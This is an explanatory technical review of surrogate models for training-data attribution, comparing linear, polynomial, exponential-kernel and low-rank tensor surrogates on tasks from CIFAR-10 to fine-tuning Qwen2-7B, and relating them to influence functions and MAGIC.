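The exponential in the kernel surrogate is a product with one factor per group, and multiplying it out gives parity terms of every order. The fit is therefore a penalized regression on all 2ⁿ parity terms, in which the penalty grows by a factor of 1/tanh(γ/2) with each additional order. With 50 groups and the default γ of 1/50, the penalty on a pair is 100 times the penalty on a single group, and the penalty on a triple is 10,000 times as large. Although the kernel surrogate has no maximum order, in practice it behaves much like a second-order surrogate with strongly penalized pair terms.

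Zhang and colleagues illustrate the need for a nonlinear surrogate with a small network that classifies points in a plane. Each training set contains the same fixed points plus one candidate point, taken from a path near the decision boundary. The network's output on a test point changes abruptly as the candidate moves along the path, and they show that a linear surrogate doesn't fit this change. But no two candidates are ever in the same training set, so the example can't show an interaction between them. A linear surrogate with one score per candidate could match every outcome exactly. The linear surrogate in the illustration was presumably fitted to the candidate's position rather than to a mask.

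Their comparison of surrogates on four applications is better evidence. The polynomial kernels use the same kind of penalty as the exponential kernel.

| Application | Linear | Order 1, penalized | Order 2, penalized | Order 3, penalized | Exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 random groups | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Modular arithmetic, 25 groups | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
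| Example prompts for a language model | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Robot tasks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The order-2 surrogate beat both linear versions in every row. In modular arithmetic, the penalty alone accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the linear surrogate and the exponential kernel. This is unsurprising, because the linear surrogate had 26 coefficients and only 40 training subsets to fit them. For CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came with the pair terms.

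All the surrogates may predict poorly on CIFAR-10, though. Zhang and colleagues don't define their error scale, but in another test, the error approaches 1 when they make the kernel so wide that its predictions hardly vary. This suggests that 1 is roughly the error from always predicting the mean. If the same scale applies to CIFAR-10, the exponential kernel does no better than always predicting the mean, and the other surrogates do worse.

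The kernel surrogate also ranked subsets by their outcomes better than the linear surrogate did. The rank correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.30 on modular addition, from 0.44 to 0.52 on a quadratic version, and from 0.76 to 0.80 on the robot tasks. For the two arithmetic tasks, only ten subsets were left for testing.

For language model prompts, the parts were 50 worked examples rather than training data, and each prompt contained four. The correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.37 on sentiment classification and from 0.43 to 0.54 on a task about coin flips. Four examples form six pairs, so the 80 prompts used for fitting contained at most 480 of the 1,225 possible pairs. The surrogate had no data on most pairs, and some of its advantage probably comes from the penalty.

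### Estimating outcomes without retraining

Zhang and colleagues avoid training a model for every subset by assuming that the model's outputs change linearly with its weights near the starting point. They compute the gradient of the output for each example once and compress it with a random projection. For each subset, they then fit a small logistic regression with these gradients as features to estimate how training on the subset would change the weights, and hence the loss on the test data.

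Outputs that are linear in the weights can still depend on the data in a non-additive way. Suppose a model has one weight, which each training example pulls towards 1 and a penalty pulls towards 0. If the pulls are equally strong, k identical examples give a weight of k/(k + 1), which is 0 for no examples, 1/2 for one and 2/3 for two. The discrete derivative for two examples is 2/3 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = −1/3, so the shortcut captures the redundancy between them. It can't capture interactions that arise when one group of data changes what the network learns from another, because it keeps the gradients fixed.

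The average error of the linear approximation was 1.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, 2.4 per cent on modular arithmetic, and about 0.5 per cent on the other two applications. The abstract gives "less than 2%". These percentages are relative to the output, and an interaction is much smaller than the output. If the output is 4.00 with neither of two groups, 4.02 with either one and 4.05 with both, the discrete derivative is 0.01, while 1 per cent of the output is 0.04. The approximation can therefore predict outputs accurately and still be useless for estimating interactions, unless its errors are similar across subsets and cancel.

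### Limiting the rank instead of the order

A surrogate can also include interactions of every order if it restricts how they combine. Heidari and colleagues do this with tensor networks. A tensor is an array with any number of dimensions, and the outputs for all masks of n groups fill one with n dimensions of length two. Their simplest surrogate is a sum of R products, each with one factor per group:

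g(m) = Σ (α₁ + β₁m₁)(α₂ + β₂m₂)…(αₙ + βₙmₙ)

Each of the R products has its own values of α and β, so the surrogate has 2nR parameters. The smallest R for which the surrogate can reproduce a function exactly is the function's CP rank, named after a standard tensor decomposition.

Rank and order are very different measures of complexity. An AND of ten groups and a parity of ten groups both have order ten but rank one, because each is a single product. Ten interchangeable groups need two products, the constant 1 and the product of all the (1 − mⱼ). A linear function in which all n groups have non-zero scores has order one but rank n, although two products with large coefficients of opposite sign can approximate it closely.

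Heidari and colleagues derive the order of the average accuracy, and a limit on its rank, for a model that must combine facts to answer test questions. They assume that the model answers each question correctly exactly when its training data include all the groups that the question requires. The order is the largest number of groups that any question requires. The rank is at most the number of questions, and equals it if no two questions share a group. Questions that require more facts therefore raise the order but not this limit on the rank.

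If several groups can supply the same fact, the order for a single question becomes the total number of groups that supply any of its facts. Each fact with more than one source contributes a difference of two products, so each such fact doubles the rank. A question that needs two facts with three sources each has order six and rank four. With 24 groups, a surrogate of rank four has 192 adjustable numbers, while one with every term up to order six has 190,051.

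They also use a second form, the tensor train, which goes through the groups in a fixed order and multiplies one small matrix per group, using a different version of the matrix depending on whether the group is kept or removed. Matrix size limits how much information about earlier groups can affect later steps. If the sources of each fact are next to one another, 2 × 2 matrices are enough for a single question, because the calculation only tracks whether a source of the current fact has appeared and whether all earlier facts were covered. If the sources are scattered, the required size doubles for every fact whose sources lie on both sides of a given point in the order. 2 × 2 matrices can also represent linear functions, whatever the order of the groups.

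A surrogate can represent a low-rank interaction compactly, but fitting the surrogate to random masks may not uncover that interaction. Parities, for example, have rank one but are still hard to find.

### A reasoning task with 24 groups

Heidari and colleagues tested the surrogates on small transformers that learned to add in several steps. Each problem starts with a number from 0 to 30 and applies three additions in turn, wrapping around to 0 after 30. Each addition, such as "add 4", has a name whose meaning the model has to learn from its training data. For two of the three names in each problem, the model had to learn the meaning from optional data, which contained three interchangeable groups for each name. The third name was always in the training data.

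The names for ten sequences of additions came from the 24 groups. For each sequence, the output was the average log-probability of the correct final answer over all 31 starting numbers. The researchers trained a new transformer for every mask, at a keep rate of one half, and tested the surrogates on 256 other masks. They used one fifth of the masks in each budget to choose settings such as the rank and the penalty.

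The table gives the R² on the test masks for three budgets. The last two columns give errors in the predicted effect of removing groups from the full training set, using the largest budget. The first of these is for removing all three groups that teach one name, and the second is for removing a single group.

| Surrogate | R², 256 masks | R², 512 masks | R², 1,024 masks | Error, all sources removed | Error, one group removed |
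|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups only | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| Linear | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 2.74 | 1.18 |
| Order 2 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 2.13 | 0.96 |
| Order 3 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 3.87 | 1.33 |
| Order 3, few terms | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 6.29 | 3.14 |
| Exponential kernel | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 2.10 | 1.01 |
| Sum of products (CP) | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.94 | 0.78 |
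| Tensor train | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.40 | 0.56 |
| Tensor tree | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 3.39 | 0.56 |

Pair terms improved predictions at every budget, even with 256 masks, which was fewer than the number of terms. The surrogate could still be fitted because it used a ridge penalty, and the rule about spare masks applies only to fits without a penalty.

If the output takes one value when the model knows both names and another when it doesn't, we can calculate the best possible score for each surrogate. At a keep rate of one half, single groups account for 40 per cent of the variance, pairs for 41 per cent, triples for 16 per cent and larger sets for 3 per cent. The highest possible R² is therefore 0.40 for a linear surrogate and 0.81 for a second-order one. With 1,024 masks, about 819 of them available for fitting, the least-squares formula predicts an R² of about 0.70 for the second-order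 surrogate, fairly close to the measured 0.65. More masks would improve this surrogate, but it still couldn't match the tensor train.

Third-order terms could in principle raise the limit to 0.97, but a third-order surrogate has 2,325 terms, far more than the number of masks, and it did no better than the second-order one. The sum of products and the tensor train predicted better with 512 masks than any other type did with 1,024. The tensor tree, another low-rank form, arranges the groups in a hierarchy and did worse than the linear surrogate.

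The experiment favors the tensor surrogates in two ways. First, when the training data don't include a name, the setup makes the transformer treat it as "add 0", so missing names always produce a wrong answer. This creates almost exactly the function that the theorem describes. Second, the tensor train could choose between a shuffled order of the groups and one based on which groups teach the same name, information that the polynomial surrogates didn't have. However, the sum of products doesn't benefit from the order and did nearly as well as the tensor train.

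All the surrogates in the table, including the linear one, contain a correction for the number of groups kept. A curved function of that number is equivalent to giving every pair the same score and every triple the same score, so the surrogate labeled linear already includes a simple form of interaction. A strictly linear surrogate might do slightly worse. The results were similar across three random seeds, but all three used the same task.

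### Removing every source of a fact

In the idealized version of this task, a model that loses all three sources of a name loses the full 1 point for a correct answer. The best linear surrogate predicts a loss of 0.66, and the best second-order surrogate predicts 0.94. The improvement comes entirely from pairs of sources that teach different names, because the sources in these pairs reinforce each other. The negative scores for pairs that teach the same name cancel in this prediction, as they do for any set of interchangeable parts.

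Removing one source has no effect, since two others remain. The linear surrogate predicts a loss of 0.22 and the second-order surrogate a gain of 0.13. The second-order prediction is closer to the true value of zero, which agrees with the errors in the table. Predicting from the number of groups alone is more accurate than either surrogate, because that prediction barely changes when one group is removed.

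These ideal predictions assume unlimited masks. When all the sources of a name were removed, the second-order surrogate had slightly larger errors than the linear one with 256 or 512 masks, and clearly did better only with 1,024. The full training set is also very unlike the half-sized ones used for fitting, and errors in many small pair scores add up when every group is present. For example, the sparse third-order surrogate had a higher R² than the second-order one on random masks, but three times its error in this removal test.

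A smaller version of the task, with 12 groups, tested whether the surrogates could choose good training data. Each sequence required three names, each taught by two groups, and the surrogates had to pick four groups that covered all three names. After 160 new training runs and 17 shared ones, the linear surrogate's first choice covered all three in 65 per cent of cases and the second-order surrogate's in 90 per cent. The third-order surrogate, the exponential kernel and the tensor train succeeded in every case. Interaction terms up to third order were therefore enough on this test, although the tensor train was much better at identifying which triples of groups belonged together.

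### Fine-tuning a language model

In the test closest to ordinary use, Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on documents about people's sports and music. Five associations each linked a sport to a kind of music. Each association had two optional groups of four documents, one about the sport and one about the music, and every run also included 80 background documents. They trained on 88 different combinations of the ten groups and averaged the held-out R² over 15 ways of dividing the combinations into training and test data.

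| Surrogate | Held-out R² | Standard deviation across divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.579 | 0.048 |
| Matched pairs | 0.556 | 0.054 |
| All pairs | 0.565 | 0.109 |
| Sum of five products | 0.668 | 0.084 |
| Average of several sums of products | 0.734 | 0.061 |

The second-order surrogate predicted no better than the linear one, and its results varied more. Its 45 pair terms are a lot to fit with only 88 runs. Without a penalty, they would have to explain at least 58 per cent of the variance the linear surrogate leaves unexplained to improve on its predictions, even if every run were used in the fit. A lack of data is a weaker explanation for the matched-pair surrogate's result, because that surrogate presumably adds only the five pairs that belong to the same association. The result suggests that simple pairings of sport and music groups explain little of the remaining variance. In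 a separate analysis, second-order surrogates ranked four of the five expected pairs among the strongest, so the pair terms identified real interactions without improving the overall predictions.

The sum of five products raised R² from 0.579 to 0.668. It has 100 parameters for 88 runs, so the result depends heavily on the penalty and on where the fitting starts. When Heidari and colleagues started the fit from eight points and kept the best, R² was 0.616, but averaging the predictions of all eight raised it to 0.719. Part of the advantage of the averaged surrogates therefore comes from smoothing out unstable fits.

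The standard deviations don't show how certain the improvement is, because every division uses the same 88 runs. Those runs also share one random seed, so some of the differences between them may be retraining noise. The result is encouraging for low-rank surrogates, but confirming it would take another set of fine-tuning runs.

### Other classifiers

Two experiments with simple classifiers test pair terms more fairly, because both divided the training data into ten groups, giving only 1,024 possible subsets, and retraining gave the same result every time. Heidari and colleagues compared a linear surrogate with a polynomial of order two or three, whichever did better on separate validation masks. The table gives the median R² on all subsets not used for fitting or validation.

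| Data | Masks | Linear | Order 2 or 3 | Tensor train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 128 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| News articles | 256 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| News articles | 512 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Phone sensor readings | 128 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Phone sensor readings | 256 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Phone sensor readings | 512 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

For the news articles, interaction terms removed about 90% of the linear surrogate's error once 256 masks were available. The task was not designed to contain interactions, and a standard polynomial did almost as well as the tensor train. The classifier was naive Bayes, which only counts how often words appear in each class, so the result is weak evidence about neural networks.

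On the sensor readings, the polynomial predicted slightly better than the linear surrogate with few masks but much worse with 512 masks. The number of terms can't explain this, since a third-order polynomial in ten groups has only 176. A few subsets with extreme losses may be responsible. In a related test on the same data, errors in Shapley values, which depend heavily on nearly empty and nearly full subsets, were about 40 times as large as errors in Banzhaf values. A subset with an extreme loss can distort the fit if it is used for fitting, or dominate the test error if it is held out.

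Heidari and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a neural language model, to classify news articles, but for this task they report the surrogates' errors in estimating single scores. With 128 masks, the second-order surrogate had larger errors than the linear one for both Banzhaf values (0.20 against 0.17) and Shapley values (0.37 against 0.36). KernelSHAP's error for Shapley values was 0.12. As with masked inputs, pair terms are not worth adding when the goal is to estimate single scores.

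### Small removals and additive scores

Many methods for attributing a prediction to training data do not fit a surrogate. Influence functions calculate how the prediction would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. To predict the effect of removing a group, users add up the scores of its examples, which amounts to a linear surrogate.

Zhang and colleagues show how such scores are related to those of a fitted linear surrogate. If the output has no interactions above order two and each part is kept with probability p, the linear score of part i is

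(effect of removing i from the full training set) − (1 − p) Σ bᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all other parts j. The two kinds of score agree if interactions are weak or if the masks remove very little. In a test on logistic regression with 455 medical records, the surrogate's masks removed only 25 records at a time. Its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects of removing each record, and influence functions reached 0.97.

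Additive predictions work better for small removals because these seldom remove both members of a pair. If single parts and pairs each explain half the variance at a keep rate of 0.5, the linear R² is 0.50. At a keep rate of 0.99, it rises to 0.96 if the average effects and interactions stay the same.

MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom presented in 2025 as near-optimal data attribution, calculates the effect of each training example's weight by differentiating through the entire training run, with the random choices held fixed. This removes the approximations in ordinary influence functions and the noise from retraining. But MAGIC still predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the scores of its examples, so it could predict small random removals well even if there are strong interactions that appear only when larger or carefully chosen groups are removed.

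Researchers have also added interactions to scores of this kind without fitting a surrogate. In 2020, Basu and colleagues proposed a second-order influence function for groups, and GRASP, from June 2026, extends additive scores with a term for interactions between training examples. Researchers can limit the calculation to pairs within the group. A group of 200 photographs has 19,900 pairs, compared with 1.25 billion in all of CIFAR-10.

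Removing small amounts of training data usually has additive effects, but redundant data are the main exception. In the 12-group reasoning task, two groups teach each name, so removing any single group from the full training set gives a score of zero. When Heidari and colleagues used these scores to choose training data, only 10 per cent of the choices covered all the required names, compared with 65 per cent for a linear surrogate fitted to much smaller subsets. They caution that this doesn't show that surrogates are better than influence methods in general, because they designed the task so that removing a single group would be uninformative.
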